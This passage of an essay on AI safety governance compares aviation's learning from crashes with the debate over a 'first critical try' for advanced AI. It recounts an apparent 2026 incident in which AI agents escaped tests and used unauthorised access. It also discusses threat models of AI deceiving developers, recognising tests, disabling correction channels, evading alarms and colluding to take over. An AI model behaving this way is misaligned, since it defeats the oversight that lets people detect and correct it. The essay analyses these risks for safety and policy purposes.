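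Other proposals focus on reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the worst of these, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Sen. Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

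Two years before the break-in, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary national reporting hub and asked where a whistleblower at an AI company would go. Pilots can go to NASA's confidential reporting system. An employee who saw the agents' messages in May might have used something similar to alert someone outside the team running the tests. But NASA's system also relies on the limited immunity that the FAA gives pilots, which a hub with no regulator behind it could not offer.

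Companies' main worry is liability. The maintainers of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, hoped that companies would contribute their own cases. Eight years later few do, and the maintainers blame the law of damages, because a company that documents a harm records evidence for a lawsuit against itself. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* reports warnings that a broad duty to report incidents would increase litigation and compliance costs.

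Aviation limits this conflict with a rule about evidence. No part of an NTSB board report on an accident may be used in a civil suit for damages, according to NTSB's *General Counsel*. Victims' families can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence. AI law could adopt the same rule and still impose stricter liability of the kind Hawley proposed at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A company would pay for the harm it caused, but plaintiffs could not use its report to the investigators as evidence against it.

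Trade secrecy looks like a weaker objection to a public investigation board after the OpenAI investigation. METR and Redwood included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and left out some figures. So secrecy restricted what they could publish more than what they could read. A public board could work under similar limits, as long as it, rather than the company, had the final say on redactions.

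Agreeing on what counts as an incident is harder. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that "did or could have caused harm". This would cover the break-in and probably all its precursors, but it might also cover thousands of blocked or trivial attempts, since a single test can involve tens of thousands of agents. California's definition is too narrow and leaves out almost every near miss.

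The close encounters over Washington posed the same difficulty, and the NTSB used a narrower threshold to pick out the serious ones. AI regulators could start by asking whether an agent left its test environment, gained control it was not given, or tampered with its own records. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

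### A learning loop, or a company's choice?

A hopeful reading of the break-in is that the AI industry has begun to learn from its failures without waiting for deaths. Six weeks after the attack, anyone could read accounts from the victim, the company responsible and outside investigators. The FAA acted on cargo holds only after ValuJet's passengers died, whereas OpenAI rebuilt much of its research security after an event that injured nobody. Wijk and colleagues call their investigation "an excellent precedent". It also corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive, which is a good reason to have outsiders investigate.

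The less hopeful reading fits the later stages better. OpenAI chose the investigators, agreed on their questions and could edit their report. The investigators were not asked to recommend better safeguards, and no federal agency could have made a recommendation binding. OpenAI had also seen its agents escape before, but it resumed testing after a partial repair and changed its practice only after a later warning. Its good conduct would not help much if another company chose not to disclose a failure.

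OpenAI now accepts part of this criticism. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that Congress had still not passed a federal framework. A company can sincerely support regulation and still prefer a mild version, so OpenAI's position on compulsory investigation will be more informative than its general support for rules.

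The break-in therefore shows that an AI failure can leave excellent evidence that outsiders can use well, at least while people can still shut the system down. People disagree about whether lessons from such a failure apply to much more capable systems. The break-in is much weaker evidence that the next investigation will be as open. The lawsuit filed in September may produce a fuller account of the decisions made in June and July, because a court can compel records that METR could only request, but a settlement could leave those records sealed.

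## What the aviation cases share, and why the method worked

In each of the five main aviation cases, someone saw a sign of the danger before the accident that made the danger famous. Together, these accidents killed 1,045 people.

| Case | Sign of danger beforehand | Deaths | First warning to binding action | Main causes of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | A test cabin cracked at a window corner, but only after 18,000 pressurisations | 56 | 7 months (September 1953 to April 1954) | A misleading test, then a wrong guess about the first crash |
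| DC-10, 1974 | Another DC-10 lost the same door, and the NTSB described the fault and the remedies | 346 | 21 months (June 1972 to March 1974) | The FAA let the manufacturer advise repairs instead of ordering them |
| TWA 800, 1996 | A nearly empty centre tank exploded at Manila | 230 | 18 years (May 1990 to July 2008) | Faith in preventing sparks, unsuitable equipment, slow rulemaking and a cost-benefit test |
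| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | A Boeing test pilot reacted too slowly in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic | 346 | Over 6 years (2012 to March 2019) | Boeing had no record of telling the FAA, and both relied on pilots |
| Potomac, 2025 | A helicopter and a jet nearly collided, and controllers proposed moving the route | 67 | About 12 years (2013 to January 2025) | Nobody had a duty to act on the proposal |

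The starting dates involve some judgement. The DC-10 count could start in July 1970, when the door blew off in a pressure test, and the MAX count could start with the Lion Air crash, which would shorten the delay to 135 days.

Regulators usually moved much faster after the deaths. Britain withdrew the Comet's certificate within four days of the second crash. The FAA ordered the DC-10 repairs within four days, grounded the MAX within three and restricted the airspace over the Potomac at once. Lasting repairs took longer, but the speed of these emergency measures suggests that regulators could have acted earlier if they had been convinced of the danger. The fuel tanks were the exception, because suitable equipment was not ready in 1996.

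### Not knowing and not acting

People use "tombstone safety" both for accidents that nobody understood in advance and for accidents that somebody could have prevented with existing knowledge. The Comet is the clearest example of the first kind. De Havilland needed a better fatigue test. A law requiring it to respond to warnings would have changed little, because the company had already tested for fatigue and believed the result.

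The NTSB had explained how the DC-10's door failed, and controllers had identified the dangerous stretch of the Potomac helicopter route. Both problems needed a decision from someone with the power to make it, and more research would have done little to help. The useful reforms for such cases are deadlines for answering safety recommendations, published reasons for refusing them, and a regulator willing to make urgent repairs compulsory.

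The other two cases are mixed. Boeing had the simulator result but the FAA had the power to ground the MAX, so the remedy was a duty to share information, which Congress strengthened in 2020. In the fuel tank case, the FAA knew that fuel vapour could explode, but nobody had yet searched the fleet for everything that might ignite it.

The nickname is fair when an agency knew enough to act and waited, but less fair when the deaths revealed a new problem that testing could not have found first, as is usually the case with the rarest faults.

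### Why testing is not enough

The FAA requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to have an average time between failures of more than a billion flight hours. Suppose engineers test such a system for $n$ hours and it never fails. If failures occur at random at a steady rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

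$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So bringing that limit down to one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. One system running day and night would need 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand systems would need 342 years. If one failure occurred along the way, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

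In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out how long it would take to see even one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. It would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault as they found it and projecting the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six faults. But engineers find the common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The best of the six programs would still have needed 45,000 years.

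In theory, engineers can get round this limit with redundancy. They can check in a laboratory that a component has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and if two such components fail independently, the chance of both failing is one in 100 million. But if even 1% of one component's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the pair will fail about once in a million flights, a hundred times as often.

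*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several such failures. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems. The collapsing floor of the Turkish DC-10 had likewise broken both sets of control cables.

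Redundant software has a similar weakness, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing, redundancy and good engineering practice all have limits, and that even together they often fall several orders of magnitude short of what regulators demand. Strigini (2025) recalls that Littlewood had been asking since the 1980s how Airbus could claim to have met its one-in-a-billion requirement for electronic flight controls.

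Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought the argument still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was trustworthy. De Havilland had the same problem with its nose section, which went through many test cycles but did not behave like a new Comet. Littlewood and Strigini rejected a fixed numerical limit for all systems, though. If a program is simple enough, engineers may be able to give good evidence that it contains no faults, which can justify more confidence than a long test.

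### Downer's aviation paradox

These arguments imply that nobody could know a new airliner was reliable enough before it carried passengers. Yet regulators keep approving new airliners, and most prove about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, explains this by arguing that regulators really depend on the record of earlier airliners rather than on the calculations. They satisfy themselves that the new airliner differs little from earlier ones and expect it to perform similarly.

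The method works only if designs change slowly. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both save weight and therefore fuel. The method also requires a great deal of flying. If an airliner has a hundred critical systems and each exactly meets the standard, one of them would be expected to fail about once every ten million hours. By the 3/n rule, it takes 30 million hours of flying to check that rate. A thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a decade to do this, and they would be carrying passengers the whole time.

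The safety record of earlier aircraft is enough to predict how a similar one will perform, but making it safer also requires investigating failures. The lessons are often specific, such as how a certain row of rivets ages in damp, salty air, so many of them don't apply to a radically new design. The method also requires the industry to survive its crashes. Each crash kills at most a few hundred people, and the public has been willing to keep flying while engineers learn from it.

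Downer's example of an airliner that broke the pattern is Concorde, the supersonic jet. Only 14 entered service, and together they made about 50,000 flights. They had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when one crashed near Paris. Even 50,000 flights without a crash would have shown only that the fatal crash rate was probably below one in 17,000 flights. At one fatal accident in three million flights, roughly the US average at the time, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been about one in 60. Concorde was therefore probably less safe than ordinary airliners, though a single crash can't show by how much.

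### Why reactors are harder to know

Downer rejects the argument, made by some supporters of nuclear power, that engineers who can build safe airliners can build safe reactors. There are too few reactors to gain comparable operating experience. About 400 were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without a break or an accident since the mid-1950s, they would have accumulated only about 200 million hours, a fifteenth of the three billion in the calculation above.

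Reactors also differ too much for experience at one plant to be strong evidence about another. They come in several basic types and generations, and builders adapt each plant to local conditions such as flood and earthquake risk. After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts said little could be learned from those designs about plants elsewhere. Downer points out that by the same reasoning, accident-free years at one plant are weak evidence that another is safe. Reactor regulators therefore depend on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators can check theirs against experience. Downer and Ramana (2020) go further in *Empires built on sand*, calling reactor safety assessments fundamentally implausible.

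Composites are the hardest case for Downer's theory, because many aviation engineers regarded the change as radical, yet it did not ruin the safety record. Downer replies that their view shows how cautiously the industry thinks about innovation. But if every successful change counts as small and Concorde counts as radical, it is hard to see what evidence could prove the theory wrong. Prior military use is only a partial answer, since by Downer's account military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners.

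A modest change can also be dangerous. The 707 that crashed near Lusaka had a stiffened version of a proven stabiliser, and the MAX was a new version of a familiar airliner. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer accepts that no rule can fully define a "light modification", so the method depends on the judgement of people under commercial pressure. He also writes that when a manufacturer is to blame for a failure, the root cause has almost always been hidden in the uncertainties of its tests and models. That describes the Comet well but not the DC-10. Five notorious cases can't show how common each kind of failure is, but they do show that Downer's account leaves out much of what goes wrong between learning a lesson and acting on it.

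Some parts of a reactor are easier to assess than an airliner. Flight software handles at least ten inputs a second, whereas an emergency shutdown system may have nothing to do for months. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system that handles one input a day, engineers could demonstrate the same reliability in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Reactor operators can also count failures of pumps and valves, which are common enough to measure, and use them to estimate the risk of a more serious failure. *Your Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on a history of American nuclear regulation, defends this kind of risk assessment and credits it with protecting Toledo, Ohio, near the Davis-Besse plant.

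These methods work less well for hazards that affect the whole site. Fukushima's safety assessment relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and on backup generators that could all fail together. Downer cites estimates that serious meltdowns have historically occurred once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. For 400 reactors, that is one every three to nine years. This record is enough to show that official predictions were too optimistic, though it is little help in assessing a particular new design. Downer makes a good case that reactors are harder to assess than airliners, but a weaker one that their risk assessments are worthless.

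### Do airlines improve after accidents?

American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and 3.8 in the early 1980s, and most other large US airlines improved too. The decline is consistent with learning, but jet engines and better navigation arrived over the same years. Researchers separate these effects by comparing airlines that had different experiences.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They wanted to know whether an airline learns more when its accidents have varied causes. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and scored their variety with

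$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of causes in category $i$. An airline whose troubles all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. They then tested whether the previous three years predicted an airline's current rate of accidents and incidents, giving recent years more weight and allowing for the airline's size, age and profits.

Airlines with more past accidents and incidents had slightly lower rates afterwards, though this result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Lower rates were more strongly associated with variety in the causes of those events. The average rate was about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. A typical increase in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer, and a typical increase in variety across an airline's events with 1.66 fewer.

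Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes make it harder to blame the pilot and stop there. An airline executive told them about two accidents that seemed unrelated. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice, and in the other, mechanics forgot to refit engine covers. When the airline looked deeper, it found that the pilot and the mechanics had all been hurrying because managers stressed on-time departures so heavily.

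The benefit of variety appeared mainly at airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from other airlines and from general improvements in technology. The study also could not assign accidents at random, and an airline tends to do better after an unlucky run even if it learns nothing. Still, the result agrees with what Madsen and colleagues found about accidents in their study of near misses.

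An older study, *Airline Safety*, found that the accident records of US domestic airlines differed less than chance alone would produce. That makes more sense if much of the learning happens above the level of the individual airline. For example, an airworthiness directive applies to every US operator of the affected aircraft, whether or not that operator has ever had a crash.

### When there are too few crashes left

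As the method prevents more crashes, it leaves investigators less to learn from. René Amalberti, a French physician who studies human error, made this argument in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001). He argued that the remaining accidents in a very safe system come from unusual combinations of ordinary events, none of which looks dangerous by itself, so reports of small incidents are a poor guide to the next disaster. Regulators respond to each rare crash with more rules and seldom remove old ones, which can make the system harder to run without making it safer.

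Few potentially hazardous crew errors end in a fatal accident. Crews make at least one such error on 68% of airline flights, according to studies cited by The Enterprise. With nearly 40 million flights a year, that would mean about 27 million flights with an error. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025.

Having so few crashes also makes it hard to tell whether a safety measure works. IATA's five-year average is about six fatal accidents a year. Suppose a new rule prevented a fifth of them, cutting the average to 4.8. Even if traffic stayed the same, analysts would need about 29 years of data from before the rule and 29 years from after it to have an even chance of telling the improvement from luck.

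Amalberti's argument is weaker if it means that progress must stop. The US fatal accident rate levelled off in the early 1990s after falling for decades, as ISHN describes, but American airlines later went more than a decade without a major crash. The worldwide rate also fell, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (IATA 2026).

The Potomac collision fits half of his description. It took an unusual combination of events, but the smaller incidents were a good guide to where it would happen.

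### What the method needs

Anyone hoping to use aviation's method elsewhere, including for AI, would need most of the conditions that made it work:

1. Failures are recoverable, and they leave evidence that people can examine.
2. Each failure does little enough harm that society will put up with several while it learns.
3. Many similar machines run for long enough to expose rare faults, and a repair designed for one can protect the others.
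4. Designs change slowly enough for old lessons to apply to new machines.
5. Investigators can get the evidence without the manufacturer's permission, and can publish findings that embarrass the regulator.
6. Somebody has the power and the duty to order a repair, and can stop the machines from running if another failure is likely to come first.

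## If an AI failure cannot be undone: the dispute over the first critical try

People could learn from the July 2026 break-in because they were still in charge afterwards. Some researchers think a far more capable AI system could fail in a way that permanently ends human control. The system might kill everyone, or leave people alive but unable to switch it off, retrain it or overrule it.

Either outcome would be an unrecoverable failure. An AI system that killed 10,000 people by shutting down a power grid would be deadlier than any air crash, but the failure would still be recoverable, because engineers could look for the cause and governments could ban the system. People could also permanently lose control of AI before anyone had died.

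| What learning from crashes needs | After a crash that kills everyone aboard | After an unrecoverable AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, and people to examine it | Investigators recover the wreckage and recorders | Evidence may remain, but nobody is free to use it |
| A society that can put up with several failures | Other people keep flying | There is no second failure to learn from |
| Similar machines that a repair can protect | Airlines repair the rest of the fleet | Nobody can repair the other copies, which may have failed too |
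| Old lessons that apply to new designs | The next airliner resembles the last | People no longer choose the next design |
| Independent investigators | A board with legal powers publishes its findings | No such board can act |
| Someone who can order a repair or stop the machines | The regulator grounds the fleet | The machines no longer obey |

A plane crash leaves every condition for learning from it intact because the people who investigate crashes and fix their causes were not on the aircraft. When Turkish Airlines 981 crashed in a forest near Paris, the engineers who could redesign its cargo door were in California and the officials who could order the change were in Washington. An unrecoverable AI failure would harm everyone, including the people who would need to learn from it.

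Some of these conditions are already weak for AI. Companies replace their models quickly, and the investigators of the July break-in worked on OpenAI's terms. Governments could strengthen these conditions by law, but no law can give people a second attempt after they have lost control. They have to learn what they need to know before then, from tests and from failures they survive, and the dispute is about whether that will be enough.

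### Bostrom on trial and error

The general argument is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed disasters long familiar to people, from poisonous foods and car accidents to Chernobyl, the world wars and the Black Death. He argued that people's attitudes to risk had developed through "trial-and-error in managing such hazards". These disasters were terrible, but humanity survived them and could try something else.

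Nobody has comparable experience of human extinction. Bostrom used the term "existential risks" for threats that could cause it or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. He concluded that ordinary risk management does not work for these threats, and that people would have to foresee such a disaster and act before one had ever happened.

The sociologist Steve Fuller disputed this in an article for the think tank IEET. He wrote that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that could kill everyone, and that they can recover from the errors of normal science. Past recoveries are poor evidence for the claim about recovery, because nobody would be around to record a failure to recover. His claim about weapons is about what humans can build and use, but the worry about AI is that a system might do things its builders could not.

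### Yudkowsky's first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Alignment means getting an AI system to choose acceptably even when it has the power to do otherwise. Yudkowsky wrote that people must get it right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, he wrote, but after that point "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

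He did not call the problem impossible. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. But he expected them to have only one try, and a deadline. Two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, he expected five others to be able to as well, so a careful developer could not solve the problem just by waiting.

Yudkowsky doubts that safe experiments are a reliable guide to the first critical try. If they were, having only one try would matter less. Developers must train a system while it is too weak to kill them, then rely on the results once it is strong enough to do so. A more intelligent system has more options, so it may show problems that weaker ones never did, and an old problem may return after a patch seemed to fix it.

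One of these problems is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky supposed that such deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, about half of those problems would first appear after systems had begun to deceive. He offered no measurement to support this guess.

Researchers can try to produce future problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps, but only to the extent that they think of the right problems, reproduce them and find remedies that still work on a stronger system.

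*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a discussion of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, summarizes the argument by separating the time before an AI has a real opportunity to betray people from the time after. Anyone who applies earlier lessons to the later system relies on "an untested theory of how minds change". De Havilland made a similarly untested assumption that a nose section it had already overloaded would wear out like a new Comet.

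### The lander, the probe and the forts

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He used historical cases to answer people who think they have a way round having only one try.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. No one could repair it in person, but its designers had foreseen problems of this general kind and built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery discharging too far, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

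The radio link let engineers correct many errors, but not one that disabled the link. Yudkowsky thinks plans to correct an advanced AI after launch have the same weakness, because they depend on the means of correction continuing to work. The AI case could be worse, because a system that wanted to avoid correction would, unlike a lander, have a motive to disable whatever its developers used to correct it.

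He used another spacecraft to show the limits of testing. Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators thought fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on the ground could reproduce those eleven months exactly.

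The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France began building in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. Some war games had suggested that the Germans might get through. In May 1940 they did, and France fell before it could use what it had learned from the breakthrough.

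Yudkowsky argues that an army can lose some battles and improve, but this doesn't give its country many tries at the war. He makes the same argument about a shoe company, which can redesign its shoes repeatedly but can go out of business only once. Similarly, developers will build and correct many AI systems, but that doesn't by itself mean they could recover from a failure of the critical one.

Yudkowsky's examples support this narrow point better than they support pessimism, because he chose cases that ended badly. Germany also had one try in May 1940, as a commenter on *Irretrievability* observed, and its plan worked. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, landed safely. Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky's argument that the odds are bad for AI rests on a further claim, that AI developers understand the inside of their systems far less well than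 NASA understood its probes.

All three failures were also recoverable for everyone else. Other armies studied the fall of France, and NASA went on to build more probes. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay said that until about 2009, roughly half of cubesats (small satellites that universities often build) failed on arrival in orbit or within days. The rate later fell to about 20%, partly because builders could buy components that had already flown on other people's satellites. Beginners improved their odds on a first attempt because people had survived earlier failures and learned from them.

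### Anything or enough

Paul Christiano, who did early work on training AI models with human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. He said Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims.

The accusation is a little unfair to the wording of *AGI Ruin*, which says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. But so much of the text explains why that information may not help that readers could easily come away with the stronger claim.

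Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question is whether people will learn enough, not whether they will learn anything. One of them compared it to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, which can't be answered by saying that selling pictures brings in money. France had learned a good deal from the First World War and was still defeated in 1940, and NASA had learned a good deal from earlier missions and still lost Mars Observer.

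This rejoinder is correct, but if the question is one of degree, showing that lessons transfer imperfectly does not show that they transfer too little. The alignment researcher Sam Marks made this reply in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. He expects a series of critical tries, because each new level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he thinks work with weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He called his disagreement with Yudkowsky quantitative and said the essay had not changed his estimate.

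In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that a try can be critical without being likely to end in disaster. His example is a sip from a bottle of water, which is a critical try if the bottle might contain a deadly poison. Nobody worries, because it almost certainly doesn't. Carlsmith also gave the moon landing as an example of a hard task that people got right the first time. They prepared for it in safer settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. There were failures during those preparations, including a fire that killed three astronauts in a launch rehearsal in 1967, but NASA could investigate them and continue.

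Carlsmith's answer leaves open whether safe settings for AI are similar enough. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the July break-in, has tried to say when they would be. He distinguishes between when AI systems start wanting to act against people and when they could succeed.

If systems start plotting while they are still fairly incompetent, people can catch them and test remedies. People will have capable and trustworthy assistants for the harder work ahead if systems become better than humans at everything long before any of them plots. The worst case is that systems start plotting at about the time they become able to succeed, and Shlegeris sees no strong reason to expect that. The July break-in is modest evidence that misbehaviour can be caught early, since people could still stop the agents.

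Yudkowsky replied that much else would change too. For illustration, he supposed there were two dozen differences between the systems people can safely test and the ones they can't. He thought it would be fatal if people saw early signs of twelve, foresaw six more and missed the last six, and a third of their remedies then failed.

The chance of survival depends on how many of the remedies must work. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a two-in-three chance of working. If people need all six, they survive only 9% of the time. If any one is enough, as with six alarms that can each trigger a shutdown, they survive 99.9% of the time. The higher figure may be too high in practice, because duplicate systems in aviation have failed together, as the DC-10's control cables did. An AI system deliberately evading alarms might evade several by the same method.

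### Can people avoid having a critical try?

Much of this argument assumes that some AI system will eventually be able to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make that assumption false. He calls the ability to take over a decisive strategic advantage, and describes several ways in which AI systems might have it:

- One system could take over without help from any other.
- A group of systems could take over if they coordinated.
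- Several systems could each seize some power within a short period, without any joint plan, and together leave people powerless.
- The same could happen over a longer period.

The best defence against a single AI system is a world that stays strong relative to it. But people may need other AI systems for that, for example to defend computers against a superintelligent hacker, and those defenders might be able to take over if they joined forces with the attacker. Developers could try to stop them communicating, but the systems might still seize power at about the same time if a war or natural disaster gave them all an opportunity. Carlsmith thinks cases spread over a longer period are easier to handle, because people have more time to notice and correct each one.

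So removing one critical try may create another. The new one is safer in that several systems have to go wrong instead of one, but how much safer depends on how alike they are. Systems from companies that use similar data and training methods could share the same fault, as two copies of a flight program do. Yudkowsky adds that if people plan to have AI systems keep one another in check, they still have to get that plan right the first time.

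Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI that makes a critical try seem likely. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades because organisations and laws adapt slowly. They also expect people to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. AI's power would then depend on what people allow it to do, which they could limit with familiar measures such as monitoring and restricted access.

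This is close to how aviation introduces new technology, and it is the basis of the case for gradual deployment. If companies release somewhat better systems to many users at short intervals, faults should appear while they are still small. Yudkowsky objects that nobody can tell whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a clever thief would return the ten.

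The July break-in also weakens the reassurance that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from AI's slow spread through the economy. The agents used access that nobody had given them, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. Slow adoption gives little protection against a failure inside the company that builds the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the idea that such a failure would quickly become a takeover, because escaped agents would still have to acquire power in a world that can fight back.

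Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a strategy in which developers give top priority to safeguards that let them notice a misaligned model and change course, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. They would not have to solve alignment first. If the safeguards held, a misaligned model would be a recoverable failure. Viking 1 had a safeguard of this kind that worked for six years, until an error disabled it.

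### An illustration: surviving the lessons

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of failures people need. It is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true values. Suppose people must learn from $k$ serious failures before they can build advanced AI safely, and each failure has a probability $q$ of being unrecoverable. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is:

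$$P = (1-q)^k$$

For aviation, the chance $q$ that a failure is unrecoverable is zero, so the chance $P$ of recovering from every failure is 100%, however many crashes the industry needs. With $q = 0.1$ and $k = 10$ failures, $P$ is about 35%, so at least one failure would probably be unrecoverable even though each has a 90% chance of being recoverable.

The risk need not stay the same. If the first failure has risk $q_1$, the second $q_2$ and so on, the chance is the product of the separate chances of recovery. When the risks are small, this depends mainly on their sum:

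$$P = (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_k) \approx e^{-(q_1+q_2+\cdots+q_k)}$$

| Risk that a failure is unrecoverable | Failures needed | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each time | 10 | 35% |
| 1% each time | 10 | 90% |
| 10% each time, but safe tests supply half the lessons | 5 | 59% |
| 10% at first, then a fifth lower after each failure | 10 | 63% |
| 1% at first, then two percentage points higher each time | 10 | 34% |
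| 1% at first, then double each time | 7 | 18% |
| 10% each time, but people act on only every second failure | 20 | 12% |

If the risk that a failure is unrecoverable rises steadily from 1% to 19% over ten failures, people have a 34% chance of surviving all ten. That is almost the same as with a constant 10% risk, because the risks add up to the same total. But early lessons become much more valuable. If people needed only the first five failures, their chance of surviving them would be 77%. This supports Christiano and Shlegeris, who want to learn as much as possible from weak systems. If the risk starts at 1% and doubles each time, people still have a 72% chance of surviving five failures, but only an 18% chance of surviving seven, and the eighth is certain to be unrecoverable. Surviving five failures would then be a poor reason to expect to survive more.

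Lessons that carry over reduce the number of failures people need to learn from and make later ones less dangerous. If the lessons from each failure cut the risk from the next by a fifth, the chance of surviving ten failures rises from 35% to 63%. Most of the remaining danger comes from the first few failures, before people have learned much.

The calculation is too pessimistic if tests and theory can replace failures altogether, since $k$ could then be zero. It is too optimistic if one failure makes the next more likely, for example if a company trains new models on records of the old ones' misbehaviour.

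Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used similar arithmetic in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. He expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If each of two tries had a one-third risk of failure, the chance of succeeding at both would be 44%. After allowing for poor understanding of AI and competition between companies, he put the chance of failure on the current course at 80% or 90%. These risk estimates are judgements, and the arithmetic only shows how quickly moderate risks add up.

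### What the two sides could find out

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could investigate before a critical try. The most important is how well lessons transfer from one generation of AI to the next. Researchers can test this by checking whether a safeguard that worked on an older model also works on a newer one. If safeguards often failed, that would strongly support Yudkowsky's view, but if they usually worked, that would support Marks's view less strongly, because every model tested would still be too weak to take over.

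The comparison is also harder because AI systems can recognise tests. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a spacecraft whose software has one setting for tests and another for flights with astronauts. The setting affects much of what the software does, and nobody can read the code. Engineers could test the spacecraft for years and learn little about how it would behave with a crew. Researchers could learn more about how an AI system would behave in real use by making tests more realistic or finding better ways to read its internal workings.

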